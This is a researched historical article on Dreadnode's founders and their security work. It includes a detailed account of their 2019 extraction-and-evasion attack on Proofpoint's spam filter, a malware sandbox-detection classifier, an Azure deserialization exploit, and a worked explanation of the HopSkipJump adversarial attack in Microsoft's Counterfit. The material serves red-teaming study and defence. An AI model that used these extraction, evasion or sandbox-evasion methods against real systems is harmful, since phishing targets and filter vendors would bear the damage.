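# The founding of Dreadnode and the earlier security careers of Will Pearce and Nick Landers

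## The founders and their years in security consulting

Dreadnode is a US company that builds tools for attacking AI systems and for using AI to attack computer systems. Will Pearce and Nick Landers founded it around 2023. Both came from offensive security, which involves attacking computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. They worked together at Silent Break Security, a consulting firm in Lehi, Utah. Pearce then left for AI security jobs at Microsoft and NVIDIA. Landers stayed through the firm's sale to a larger company, NetSPI, and eventually ran research there.

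Most published accounts of what led Pearce and Landers to start Dreadnode come from the two founders and their investors. Readers can check parts of these accounts against conference programmes, course listings and employers' pages from the time.

### Penetration tests, red teams and attacks on models

In a penetration test, consultants attack an agreed application or network for a set period and report the weaknesses they find. A red team instead imitates a real attacker to test an organisation's defences, including people and procedures as well as software. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs such exercises on request, and *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, its account of one of them, gives the purpose as assessing how well an organisation detects and responds to an attack. Stealth therefore matters much more than in a penetration test, and the security company LevelBlue explains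 that a red team puts great effort into staying hidden from the client's own security staff.

Machine-learning models gave these teams a new kind of target. A spam filter or fraud scorer learns its behaviour from training examples, and it can fail in ways that a program with hand-written rules does not. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such models and defences against them. An AI red team targets these models and the systems that train and run them. Five types of attack make up most of the basic syllabus. They were the core of a two-day class that NVIDIA taught at Black Hat, a large security conference (NVIDIA, 2023), and of the class that NVIDIA and Dreadnode taught there together a year later (NVIDIA, 2024).

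- Extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers to many inputs.
- Evasion means changing an input so that a model misclassifies it.
- Inversion means using a model's answers to reconstruct the kind of data it trained on.
- Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Poisoning means slipping bad examples into the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing.

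Poisoning requires a way to influence the training data. The other four attacks may require only the ability to send inputs and read the answers. *Traditional ML Red Teaming*, a page in Dreadnode's product documentation, explains why that can be enough. A model usually gives more confident predictions for records it was trained on, so an attacker can use its confidence to infer whether a record was in the training data. In inversion, the attacker keeps adjusting an input to raise the model's confidence in one class, until the input resembles a typical member of that class. Pearce and Landers became known in the field for combining extraction with evasion in a 2019 attack on a commercial spam filter.

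### Silent Break Security

Brady Bloxham started Silent Break in 2011, after carrying out cyber operations and writing offensive tools for the National Security Agency and the Defense Department, according to NetSPI's *Brady Bloxham*. On the software review site G2, the firm advertised services ranging from compliance tests to "sophisticated adversary simulations", as well as training and custom toolkits for other red teams. Much of the work was probably routine. On Clutch, a directory of business services, one financial company reported paying between $10,000 and $49,999 for tests of its code and applications in the summer of 2018, and later hired the firm again for mobile and web apps. Another client's bill was between $200,000 and $999,999.

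The red-team engagements were more elaborate. *Modern Red Team Infrastructure*, a NetSPI post about Silent Break's own methods, divides an operation into four stages. First, someone at the client opens a phishing message and runs the attackers' code. A second program then maintains access to the network. In the third stage, an operator works through the network by hand, looking for more machines and higher privileges, and in the fourth, the team takes data out. Silent Break used separate servers and tools for each stage so that a defender who discovered one of them would not stop the whole operation.

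This is also a reason for red teams to write their own tools. Makers of antivirus products can download public hacking tools and update their products to recognise them. In NetSPI's *Why Offense in Depth is Vital to Red Team Operations*, Bloxham argues that a red team will sometimes get caught and needs other tools to carry on with, because a determined attacker would have them. The course listing in Black Hat's *Dark Side Ops* (2019) adds that operators who have only ever used "off the shelf" tools do not know what to do when those tools stop working. Silent Break had an interest in this argument because it sold both custom tools and classes in making them. The argument is still sensible, and lystena (2019), a student who took one of the classes, agreed in *Venturing into the Dark* that unmodified open-source tools often fail against a modern Windows machine.

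In *Dreadnode*, an interview published by Decibel, one of Dreadnode's investors, the founders fondly recall the firm's reputation for custom tooling and for breaking into networks "that others could not". The tooling is easy to confirm, but the comparison with other firms is the founders' own judgment.

A programme from the hacker conference DerbyCon, dated 7 September 2019, lists Landers as Silent Break's technical lead and Pearce as its senior security consultant and data operations lead. Landers's work covered consulting, red-team operations, malware development and research. Pearce's covered consulting, red-team operations and "data operations". Their DerbyCon talk, *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), gives some idea of what "data operations" meant, as it was about how a red team could use machine learning in its own work.

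One of their examples was sandbox detection. Security products often open a suspicious file in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, to watch what it does. A sandbox usually runs different programs from an employee's laptop, so a small classifier can often identify one from the list of running processes, and malware that detects a sandbox can do nothing while it is there. Landers and Pearce also promised code for working out which accounts control which others in a Windows network, and for training a reinforcement-learning program (one that learns by trial and reward) to operate like a human attacker.

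Years later, in the Decibel interview, the founders said that at Silent Break they had tried detecting sandboxes from process lists, using reinforcement learning to find paths through networks, and predicting an operator's next command. The 2019 abstract supports their account of the first two. The founders said the work was "all cool" but lacked a "so what" moment.

### Dark Side Ops

Both men also taught "Dark Side Ops", Silent Break's course in writing malware for red teams. By September 2019 Landers had been presenting it for more than three years and Pearce for more than two. An early version was advertised as a way to end students' dependence on other people's tools. According to *Dark Side Ops*, Black Hat's 2015 listing, students would compile and deploy a program that the trainers used on engagements. By October 2019 the firm had rebuilt the course as "Malware Dev", which lasted two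 days, carried 16 credit hours and let students take the source code home. A sequel covered simulating adversaries.

Carnal0wnage's *Dark Side Ops I* (2018), a blogger's review of both classes, is the best account of what they taught. Students built Slingshot and Throwback, two of Silent Break's implants (programs that an attacker leaves running on a compromised machine), then added modules for recording keystrokes and stealing passwords. The sequel went from setting up servers to writing a rootkit, which hides in the core of the operating system. The reviewer recommended the classes but thought they had "a bit of an identity crisis", with too many hours spent adjusting C code, very little about moving from one machine to the next, and nothing on Linux or Macs. The reviewer also thought five days would have been better than two. At the 2019 sequel in Las Vegas, lystena counted 21 students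 and three trainers, and thanked "Nick, Brady" and the team for the material.

It is unclear whether Landers founded the course. NetSPI's *Nick Landers*, a later staff profile, describes him as its founder. His 2019 biographies call him its author and presenter for over three years, which may not reach back to the 2015 listing, so "author" is the safer description. Landers had spent years teaching other professionals to build attack software, and Pearce had taught alongside him for much of that time.

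### NetSPI and the Azure flaw

NetSPI, a security-testing company in Minneapolis, bought Silent Break in December 2020. Bloxham became its chief technology officer, and the Silent Break staff stayed in Lehi and elsewhere in the US. NetSPI's announcement focused mostly on the software it was acquiring, including Silent Break Central, a program for simulating attackers. It also listed the training Silent Break would bring: malware development, adversary simulations and "offensive machine learning". Silent Break was already teaching that last subject about three years before Dreadnode existed, and Dreadnode later used the same phrase to describe its own business, according to SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems*.

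Landers rose from director to vice president of research at NetSPI. His best-documented work there concerns a flaw in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure keeps each customer's accounts and data in a separate "tenant", which other customers should not be able to enter.

The flaw was in the Power Platform, a set of Microsoft tools for automating office work. An automation in the cloud often needs access to a database in the customer's own building, so Microsoft supplies a gateway, a program that the customer installs inside its network. The gateway connects outwards to a message relay in Azure, formerly called the Service Bus Relay, and waits for requests. Programs called Power Platform connectors, which Microsoft runs on its own machines, send the requests and read the replies.

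Landers had been looking for a way from the cloud into a customer's network. NetSPI explains in its technical write-up how the research ended up going in the opposite direction.

The messages on the relay are serialised data. The sender converts an object in its memory into text, and the receiver rebuilds the object from that text. Microsoft's code let the text specify which type of object to rebuild. This is dangerous because rebuilding certain types makes the receiver run code, and whoever writes the message can choose one of them. Microsoft had added a filter to check the type names, but it accepted every type from any library whose name began with one of a few Microsoft prefixes. One such type was a dictionary, a container for other objects. The filter did not check a dictionary's contents, so a dangerous object inside one could get through.

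Attacking a customer's gateway would have required that customer's relay keys, which an outsider would rarely have. Landers could attack Microsoft's end with just a gateway of his own, because the owner receives its keys during installation. He wrote a fake gateway, attached it to the relay and set up an ordinary automation to contact it, although even a connection test would be enough. The fake gateway replied with the malicious object, the connector rebuilt it, and the code ran on Microsoft's machine.

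Different connectors used different machines. NetSPI chose one with little obvious isolation and loaded Slingshot, the implant from the Dark Side Ops labs, into its memory. That gave NetSPI full control of a computer deep inside Microsoft's service. The flaw crossed customer boundaries because this computer held credentials for the service behind the connectors, not just for the customer whose automation had called it. NetSPI calculated that the credentials gave access to at least 1,300 secrets and certificates in about 180 vaults, the stores where Azure keeps passwords and keys. This figure counts everything accessible, whether or not anyone took it. Once it was clear that other customers' data was exposed, NetSPI gave up its access and reported the flaw.

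Microsoft received the report in September 2022 and watched a demonstration in October. It rebuilt the filter around a much stricter list of permitted types, with separate versions for the gateway and the cloud. The fix reached the public cloud in November and the remaining regions in December.

The write-up uses "we" throughout, so it doesn't show who did what. NetSPI's press release credits Landers by name with discovering and reporting the flaw, and his staff profile lists the write-up as his. NetSPI had reason to promote its own staff, but the credit is for a specific bug that Microsoft had to fix.

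None of this involved machine learning, but it is relevant experience for attacking AI systems if *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) is right. The paper argues that an AI product is one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. Attackers go for the weakest part of the whole system, so a red team that tests only the model is not imitating a real attacker.

### Who worked on AI red teams

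Decibel makes a larger claim in the introduction to its interview, describing Pearce and Landers together as people who "previously built and augmented the AI red teams at Microsoft, NVIDIA" and many Fortune 500 companies. The security site OODAloop applied nearly the same words to Landers alone, without giving any evidence.

Positions with known dates make it possible to test this. For Pearce, they come mainly from his NVIDIA author page, *Will Pearce*; the programme of the 2022 Swiss Cyber Storm conference; and NVIDIA's 2024 announcement *Discover How AI Is Revolutionizing Cybersecurity at Black Hat and DEF CON*. For Landers, the main source is NetSPI.

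| Date | Founder | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Landers | Technical lead, Silent Break Security | Landers and Pearce |
| September 2019 | Pearce | Senior security consultant and data operations lead, Silent Break Security | Landers and Pearce |
| Between 2019 and 2022 | Pearce | Red team lead, Azure Trustworthy ML team, Microsoft | NVIDIA |
| July 2021 | Landers | Director of research, NetSPI | NetSPI |
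| August 2022 | Landers | Head of adversarial R&D, NetSPI | NetSPI |
| 2022 | Pearce | Security researcher, AI red team, NVIDIA | Swiss Cyber Storm |
| Around the end of 2022 | Landers | Vice president of research, NetSPI | NetSPI |
| August 2024 | Pearce | Cofounder and chief executive, Dreadnode | NVIDIA |
| Undated | Landers | Cofounder and chief technology officer, Dreadnode | OODAloop |

The evidence supports the claim about Pearce but not about Landers. The training organisation SANS says Landers previously led the red team at Silent Break and then became vice president of research at NetSPI, and the dates make a staff job at Microsoft or NVIDIA in between unlikely. SecurityWeek also distinguished the founders' backgrounds, reporting that Pearce came from NVIDIA's AI red team and Landers from NetSPI.

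"Augmented" could include outside help. SANS mentions that Landers taught Dark Side Ops privately to companies' internal teams, and NetSPI counted most of the largest cloud providers among its clients. Some of that work may have reached an AI red team, but no public document shows that it did. In the founders' interview with Decibel, Pearce says NVIDIA "told us" to go and solve the hardest problem they could think of. He can be identified as the speaker because he grew up in Kentucky and refers to "Nick" in the third person, so "us" may well mean his colleagues at NVIDIA rather than Pearce and Landers.

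Landers's documented work on attacking AI begins with the 2019 spam-filter research and resumes at Dreadnode. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers present an AI agent that builds tests of other AI systems from a library of more than 45 attacks. They say human operators spend weeks on this work.

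## The 2019 attack on Proofpoint's spam filter

Proofpoint sells email security to companies, and its Email Protection product scores incoming messages to help decide which ones are spam. In their DerbyCon talk on 7 September 2019, Landers and Pearce described how they had copied the model behind one of those scores and used the copy to write emails that the real filter rated as safer. They called the code Proof Pudding. The GitHub repository dates from two days after the talk, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Proof-Pudding*. In a description preserved in AI Incident Database's *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), they wrote that the code attacks the scoring system by "stealing scored datasets" and "creating a copy-cat model for abuse".

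Pearce had bypassed mail filters before. NetSPI's list of Pearce's posts includes one from September 2018 about getting blocked Word documents past some filters by altering the start of the file, a problem that several vendors confirmed. Vendors can block a fixed trick once they know about it. Two months later, in a post now published as NetSPI's *Machine Learning for Red Teams, Part 1*, Pearce complained that defensive products learn from every attempt to bypass them. An attacker with a copy of the filter's model could look for new bypasses whenever the old ones stopped working.

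### How Pearce and Landers copied the model

The attack depended on scores that Proofpoint's filter wrote into email headers, the technical information that travels with a message and that mail programs usually hide. Anyone who got a scored email back could see how the filter had rated it. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, describes what happened next.

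Pearce and Landers sent many emails through the system and kept the scores. Each email had several scores, so they used correlation to find one that reflected the filter's overall rating of a message. They chose "mlxlogscore", which tracked the scores for spam and phishing. It was usually between 1 and 999, and a higher number meant a safer email.

They then trained a small neural network to predict that number from the words in an email. They represented each email as a "bag of words", a list of word counts that ignores word order. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the difference between its predictions and Proofpoint's real scores. After enough examples, the network could estimate the score of an email that Proofpoint had never seen.

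The copy ran on the researchers' own computer, so they could test it as often as they liked without Proofpoint noticing. They used it to find words associated with high or low scores. MITRE lists "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" among the good words, and "software", "99" and "unsub" among the bad. "Unsub" probably comes from the unsubscribe links in bulk mail, and "asset" and "calculation" turn up in ordinary business correspondence. "Tyson" is harder to explain, and may be a quirk of Proofpoint's training data or of the emails the researchers sent.

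Finally, they used these words to write malicious emails and sent them through the real filter, which gave them better scores.

### Why a copy works against the original

A copy can have a completely different internal design from the original, as long as it produces similar outputs for the kinds of input the attacker cares about.

A hypothetical filter scores emails using just three words. Every email starts with 500 points. The word "prize" subtracts 300, "meeting" adds 200 and "report" adds 100, and the filter blocks anything below 450. An attacker who sees the scores but not the rules trains a copy, which also starts at 500 but has slightly wrong values of −280 for "prize", +170 for "meeting" and +120 for "report".

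| Words in the email (invented example) | Real score | Copy's prediction | Real filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 200 | 220 | Block |
| prize, report | 300 | 340 | Block |
| prize, meeting | 400 | 390 | Block |
| prize, meeting, report | 500 | 510 | Deliver |

The copy's scores are off by as much as 40 points, but they put the four emails in the right order. An attacker could use the copy to find the last email in the table without sending any of them.

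The example also shows why the leaked scores were so useful. The filter blocks the message with or without "meeting" added to "prize", so adding the word would seem to achieve nothing if the attacker could see only the decisions. The scores show a gain of 200 points. In *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pearce and Severi (2021) generalise this into a ranking of what a model can reveal. A label alone is good for an attacker, a label with a score is better, and scores for several possible labels are best. They call extraction "the most fundamental attack primitive", recommend using it "all the time", and include Proofpoint's headers among the places to look for leaked output.

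A real filter handles far more words, and one word's effect may depend on the others. The copy becomes less reliable the more emails differ from its training examples, and when the vendor changes the original, so an attacker still has to check whether a result transfers. Results did transfer in another case in MITRE's catalogue, in which researchers trained copies of commercial translation services on the services' own translations. Inputs designed to fool the copies also made the originals mistranslate chosen words, produce vulgar language or drop whole sentences. The researchers had used published papers to find similar training data and model designs, which probably made the copies closer to the originals.

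### Proofpoint's reply

The attack was added to the CVE list, the public list of known software flaws, on 30 March 2020. The entry, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, covers Email Protection up to 8 September 2019. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted that the flaw affected every version of the product but disputed how much an attacker could gain.

One of its arguments was that "mlxlogscore" was only an interim score inside MLX, the spam engine that Pearce and Landers had copied. The product did not use it directly to block spam, so a better score did not guarantee that an email would get through. The score could still be a useful guide, because the researchers had picked it for its relationship with the spam and phishing scores.

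Proofpoint's stronger objection was that the "vast majority" of customers also used a newer spam engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. A copy trained on old scores would soon be out of date, and wording that got past the filter for one employee might fail for another. Some customers still relied on MLX alone.

The company added that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. That should help against an email sent to thousands of people, since Proofpoint can write a rule after seeing the first few. It may help less against an attacker who uses a copy to produce new wording each time. Proofpoint did not say how often it retrained MLX itself.

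The attack did not affect malware detection, because MLX dealt only with spam. An email carrying a virus would still have had to pass Proofpoint's other checks. But a phishing email can ask for a password without containing malware, and the founders later told Decibel that they made the copy to phish Proofpoint's customers.

### The severity score and the fixes

The flaw has a low severity score, 3.7 out of 10. Proofpoint published this as a "revised" score without giving the earlier one, and MITRE lists the same figure.

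Under the standard formula, the score rises because an attacker could work over the internet without an account or any help from a victim, and falls because the raters judged the attack highly complex. The only damage they counted was a small loss of confidentiality, from the leak of information about the filter. They counted no loss of integrity or availability, so they gave no weight to phishing emails that might get through as a result. Adding a small loss of integrity would raise the score to 4.8, in the medium band. Even that is modest, and a modest score seems fair for an attack that gives the attacker a better chance of delivering an email.

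Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to addresses that do not exist. Otherwise, the customer's own mail server might receive such a message and return it to the sender with the scores still attached. Customers could also stop the filter from adding scores to headers, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective.

Neither measure changes the model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that companies should usually look for this kind of fix first. Making a model resistant to attack takes much more computing and tends to reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. They offer a simple way to calculate how much accuracy is worth losing. If all errors are equally harmful, and the resistant model stops every attack while the ordinary one stops none, the largest acceptable loss is the ordinary model's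 accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of cases, that is only 0.95 percentage points, before counting the cost of training.

Spam filters probably face attacks much more often than that, so the case for resistant models is stronger here. Hiding the scores is still the obvious first step because it has almost no drawbacks. It would have made copying the filter slower and harder, though an attacker might still have managed it by observing which emails arrived.

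### How strong the evidence is

MITRE says the emails received better scores from the real system, "hence bypassing it". That conclusion goes beyond the evidence MITRE presents, which includes no figures for how many emails the researchers tested, how far the scores rose, or how many messages reached an inbox. The CVE entry is worded more cautiously and describes delivery of malicious emails as the attacker's "goal". In their interview with Decibel, the founders admitted that the work "lacked any of the normal academic rigor, but it worked".

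Proofpoint's reply is the best outside support for that last claim. The company had a strong incentive to deny that anyone could copy its scoring model, but it argued about the consequences instead. The leaked scores were probably enough to imitate one part of a commercial filter and influence its output. It is unknown how often this would have got a phishing email past all of Proofpoint's defences.

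The attack appears in several databases, but this is weaker corroboration than it seems. In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of ATLAS. The matrix organised attacks on machine learning in the style of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) says that the company and MITRE vetted the attacks in the matrix, so someone presumably checked this one. However, the matrix's *Case Studies Page* names Pearce and Landers as the people who reported the Proofpoint case, and Pearce is also listed, under Microsoft, as a contributor to the matrix itself.

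The case is now AML.CS0008 in ATLAS. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, gives much the same account and cites ATLAS. The attack was research, not a criminal campaign, and PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, another copy, labels it an "exercise".

The case for the attack's historical importance is stronger. Microsoft wrote that 2020 had brought "the first CVE for an ML component in a commercial system". It did not give the number, but CVE-2019-20634 fits the description. Automated attacks on email filters were already several years old. In *Fuzzing E-mail Filters with Generative Grammars and N-Gram Analysis*, Palka and McCoy had generated large sets of unique phishing emails to test filters. Pearce and Landers added a copy of the filter, which let them do much of the trial and error out of the vendor's sight. Microsoft similarly concluded from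 its own experience that attackers rarely steal a model for its own sake and instead go on to use it for evasion.

### Machine learning as the attacker's own tool

The rest of the DerbyCon talk was about using machine learning to help red teams. The best-documented example is the detector that spots sandboxes from their process lists.

Pearce described an early version in NetSPI's November 2018 post. It reduced each process list to three numbers: the number of processes, the number of user accounts shown as their owners, and the ratio of processes to users. One sandbox had 33 processes and four visible users, a ratio of 8.25. A normal computer had 157 processes and one visible user. Normal computers run more processes because people leave browsers, chat programs and office software open, while a sandbox starts up, runs the suspicious file and closes. The number of visible users roughly indicates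 whether the file is running with administrator rights, because Windows shows administrators who owns every process but hides many of the owners from ordinary users. Sandboxes usually run files as an administrator.

Pearce trained a small neural network on 190 lists and tried it on one normal computer and two sandboxes that opened a test document. It got all three right, which is encouraging, but three cases are far too few to give an error rate.

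Pearce and Landers later ran a larger test with Nancy Fulda of Brigham Young University, described in their 2020 paper *Machine Learning for Offensive Security*. They used 384 process lists collected through phishing emails, 60 of them from sandboxes, to compare a neural network with a decision tree, which sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree was 94.8% accurate and the network 92.7%. The team also preferred the tree because people could follow how it reached its results.

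Those percentages make the detector look better than it was, because the tree's test set contained 67 normal computers and only 10 sandboxes. A program that called everything normal would have scored 87%. The tree recognised 66 of the normal computers but missed three of the sandboxes. For a red team, a missed sandbox is the worse mistake, because it hands the malware to the defenders. Pearce and colleagues acknowledged this and called the tree's combined score for sandboxes "lower than acceptable", yet they also described both models as accurate enough to trust with automatic decisions about deploying malware, which is more confidence than the results support.

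The labels are another weakness. A human analyst judged whether each process list came from a sandbox, so the accuracy figures measure how often the model agreed with the analyst. If the analyst misread an unusual sandbox, the same mistake by the model would count as correct.

The paper describes other limits. Sandboxes could change overnight, for example by moving from Windows 7 to Windows 10, which runs more processes by default. A defender could also use evasion against the red team's own classifier, sending false numbers to the attacker's server so that it delivers the malware.

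Fingerprinting sandboxes was not new either. *SandPrint*, an earlier paper, describes submitting a program to 20 malware-analysis services over two weeks, grouping the resulting 2,666 reports by similarity, and identifying 76 sandboxes. Pearce and his colleagues claimed novelty only for applying machine learning to process lists. They published their code as *Deep-Drop* under Pearce's GitHub name, moohax, where he calls the part that delivers malware a "proof-of-concept".

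The other experiments are much less well documented. Landers and Pearce proposed using fuzzy logic to work out which accounts control which others in Active Directory, the system that manages users, computers and permissions in most Windows networks. Fuzzy logic allows degrees between true and false. In a hypothetical example, a program could combine several weak clues, such as two accounts having similar names, to estimate whether one person uses both. Their abstract does not describe the clues they used or how well the technique worked.

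A month before DerbyCon, Pearce and Landers had presented related work at BSides Las Vegas, another security conference, in a talk called *Scheming with Machines* (2019). One project analysed sequences of commands from past operations and recommended what an operator should type next. Another used reinforcement learning to teach malware to "pivot", or move from one computer to another. Such a program might scan for computers or try a stolen password, and receive a reward for each new machine it reached. Pearce's list of talks on GitHub links the presentation to Deep-Drop and two other projects, Op-Bot and Cmd-Recs, but neither conference abstract includes any results.

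Learning by trial and error is awkward for a red team that wants to stay hidden, because the program has to fail many times before it improves. A simulated network avoids this problem. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) describes CyberBattleSim, a simulated company network released in April 2021 that let researchers study how automated agents behave.

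The sandbox detector helps explain why the founders later complained that their early experiments lacked a "so what" moment. Silent Break's staff already read each process list by hand, and Pearce assumed in his 2018 post that readers would spot the sandboxes before he explained the method. The classifier could save an operator some time, but it automated a judgment that people found easy.

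## Pearce's AI red-team work at Microsoft and NVIDIA

Pearce joined Microsoft around the second half of 2020. About nine months later, in the Microsoft podcast episode *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, he said he was the red team lead for the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team and described his job as "attacking machine learning inside Microsoft". According to a conference biography from the same period, he also worked with outside partners and developed methods for testing AI systems.

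Microsoft already had an AI Red Team by then, so Pearce helped build up AI red teaming there but didn't start it. Microsoft's *3 takeaways* (2025) dates the team to 2018, as does the team's founder in a column for SC Media. Pearce's title covered only the Trustworthy ML group in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The two groups' work probably overlapped, since Microsoft's announcement of Pearce's main tool mentions "our AI red team operations", but it is unclear who reported to whom.

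Pearce's team included experienced data scientists and machine-learning engineers, whose knowledge of algorithms complemented his background in attacking networks. Sometimes the team contacted a product's developers, agreed on rules of engagement and set up a formal project. At other times Pearce picked a product from the Azure website, set it up in his team's own account, attacked it and sent the developers a report.

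Pearce found it hard to convince people that the results mattered. A penetration tester who copies a customer database shows the harm clearly, but making a model mistake a dog for a cat "doesn't quite hit home". Expense fraud was a better example. Changing one digit on a receipt can turn a $20 claim into a $30 one. Many expense systems send a claim to a person only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, such as 90%, so the attacker has to make the model misread the receipt with high confidence.

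### Counterfit

Pearce at first wrote a separate script for each attack, which took too long. Libraries of published attacks existed, but many handled only one or two kinds of data, and Microsoft had models for text, images, audio and more. He combined his scripts into a command-line program called Counterfit. "I wrote it because I needed it," he said on the podcast. The name is a pun on "fitting," another word for training a model, and Pearce also linked the name to his earlier copying of Proofpoint's spam filter.

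Microsoft made Counterfit open source on 3 May 2021, as Mackie reported in *Microsoft Lets Orgs Test Their AI Systems by Attacking Them* (2021). Pearce wrote the announcement with his colleague Ram Shankar Siva Kumar. In it, Microsoft said it had surveyed 28 organisations and 25 of them lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. The sample was small, and Microsoft was introducing a tool of this kind. When the podcast's host made a similar point about missing tools, Pearce called it "only partly true". He said that a model is a small part of a larger system, and that companies already had mature ways of securing servers and limiting access, but the people deploying the models often didn't know about them.

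Most of Counterfit's attacks come from other projects, mainly the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, two libraries of published attacks. Counterfit gives these attacks a common set of commands modelled on Metasploit, a popular hacking tool in which the user picks a target and an attack, sets some options and runs the attack. A penetration tester could therefore try an attack from an academic paper without programming it.

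*Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*, a post by an independent user on the blog Embrace The Red, describes a complete run of Counterfit against a model that recognises pictures of huskies. Counterfit created a template for the target, and the user filled in two functions. One loaded the model and some sample pictures, and the other passed a picture to the model and returned its scores. The second function could also have called a model on someone else's website, so Counterfit can work with models almost anywhere.

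The user then chose a picture of a plush toy, which the model rated 98% likely not to be a husky, and picked an attack called HopSkipJump. After the user typed `run`, Counterfit sent altered versions of the picture to the model and saved the final one next to the original.

Counterfit can also log what it sends and what comes back. Defenders can use those records to learn what an attack looks like and write rules to detect it. Pearce complained that many machine-learning systems kept usage data but no security logs.

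### How HopSkipJump turns a 5 into a 3

Microsoft's tutorial uses HopSkipJump on a model that classifies handwritten digits. The goal is to alter a picture of a 5 until the model labels it a 3. HopSkipJump needs only the model's labels, not its scores or any knowledge of how the model works.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) treats each picture as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. The pictures the model labels 5 fill a region of this space, and its edge is a decision boundary. An attacker wants a picture just across the boundary and as close as possible to the original, so that a person still sees a 5.

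The attack starts with a poor solution, made by mixing random noise into the original until the model gives a wrong answer. It then repeats four steps.

1. Find the boundary. The program blends the original with the misread picture and asks for a label. If the label is still wrong, it moves closer to the original, and if the label is 5, it moves away. By halving the gap each time, it soon reaches a picture that is only just on the wrong side.
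2. Find which way the boundary faces. The program makes many tiny random changes to this picture, starting with 100 in the first round, and gets a label for each. A change counts as +1 if the model still gives a wrong answer and −1 if it answers 5. Multiplying each change by its sign and averaging the results gives a direction that points roughly straight away from the 5s.
3. Take a step in that direction. If the new picture is back among the 5s, the program halves the step and tries again.
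4. Search for the boundary again, this time on the line between the new picture and the original.

The estimated direction is (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu)u, where x is the picture at the boundary, u is one of B random directions, δ is the small size of each change, and φ is the +1 or −1 from the label.

An invented picture with only two pixels shows how moving away from the 5s produces a picture closer to the original 5. The original has the values (0, 0), and the model gives a wrong answer whenever the two values add up to more than 10. The first search happens to find the boundary at (10, 0), 10 units from the original. Raising either pixel moves the picture further onto the wrong side, so the estimated direction is diagonal, with equal increases in both. A 10-unit step in that direction leads to about (17.1, 7.1). The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at about (7.1, 2.9),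 7.7 units from the original. Another round cuts the distance to 7.3, close to the minimum of 7.1 at (5, 5).

The tutorial's results appear in *Users/rdheekonda/cleanup (#84)*, an update to Counterfit's code by Dheekonda, a Microsoft engineer who later wrote a paper on AI red teaming with Pearce and Landers. The attack took 24,552 queries and 7.6 seconds. The model classified the original as a 5 with 99.9% confidence and the altered version as a 3 with 99.8% confidence. The 99.8% figure is odd because the attack should finish near the boundary, where the model is almost undecided.

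Getting a 3 was also partly luck, because the "targeted" setting was off and any wrong digit would have counted as a success. Producing a particular wrong label is harder. On sets of small photographs, Chen and colleagues could often produce some wrong label with barely visible changes within 1,000 queries, but they needed 2,000 to 5,000 to produce a chosen one.

HopSkipJump was still a large improvement on earlier label-only methods. After 1,000 queries against one model trained on small photographs, its altered images were a median distance of 0.56 from the originals, compared with 2.78 for the older Boundary Attack. Using fewer queries matters because the owner of an online model can limit them. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so the tutorial's attack would have taken nearly 14 minutes there. An owner might also notice thousands of almost identical pictures.

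### Counterfit's limits and its replacement

When the podcast's host asked how Counterfit helped to prevent model theft, Pearce said that it didn't, because it was an offensive tool. Defenders could use it to scan a model, fix what they found and scan it again. Counterfit had no inventory of a company's models, and Pearce said most organisations did not have one either, so they might not know what to scan.

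Pearce had no good answer when the host asked how Microsoft would keep criminals from using the tool. He expected attackers to try these methods anyway and hoped that easier attacks would push companies to defend themselves. He said that attacks on machine learning were "not really on the radar of attackers" yet and that his team "might've missed the mark completely".

The first version did less than its announcement suggested. Microsoft advertised attacks to "evade and steal AI models", but later wrote in its notes for version 1.0, preserved in *Public internal CF updates to public (#51)*, that the first release took only evasion attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Users could write their own code for stealing models, but the tool apparently came without a ready-made attack for it. The developers also admitted that the first version was hard to use beyond its basic functions.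 Some attacks crashed when the husky blogger tried them, and HopSkipJump visibly distorted the picture of the toy.

Version 1.0 added extraction and inversion attacks, along with AugLy, a Facebook library that makes ordinary changes to pictures, such as blurring them or covering them with emojis. Testing a model on these changes can reveal problems that occur even when nobody is attacking it.

MITRE also built on Counterfit. Its *Autonomous Adversary Profiles* describes an automated attacker that finds machine-learning models on a network, then uses Counterfit to run HopSkipJump and two other attacks against them.

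Development of Counterfit seems to have stopped. Ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to 4 October 2023, and the project's public page, Microsoft's *Counterfit*, still offers version 1.1.0. Microsoft's AI Red Team now uses PyRIT, an open-source tool that automates attacks on generative AI and evaluates the results. Microsoft's *AI testing and evaluation* also directs readers to an AI Red Teaming Agent in Azure AI Foundry. Microsoft probably changed tools because its products changed. Most of Counterfit's attacks try to make a classifier choose the wrong label, but a chatbot can fail by writing something harmful or revealing a secret.

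### Advice to attackers at Black Hat Europe

Pearce was still at Microsoft in 2021 when he recommended extraction as the most basic attack on a model, in a Black Hat Europe talk with Giorgio Severi, a PhD student at Northeastern University. Extraction makes HopSkipJump's need for thousands of queries much less of a disadvantage, because an attacker can send them to a copy of the model and try only the best results on the real one.

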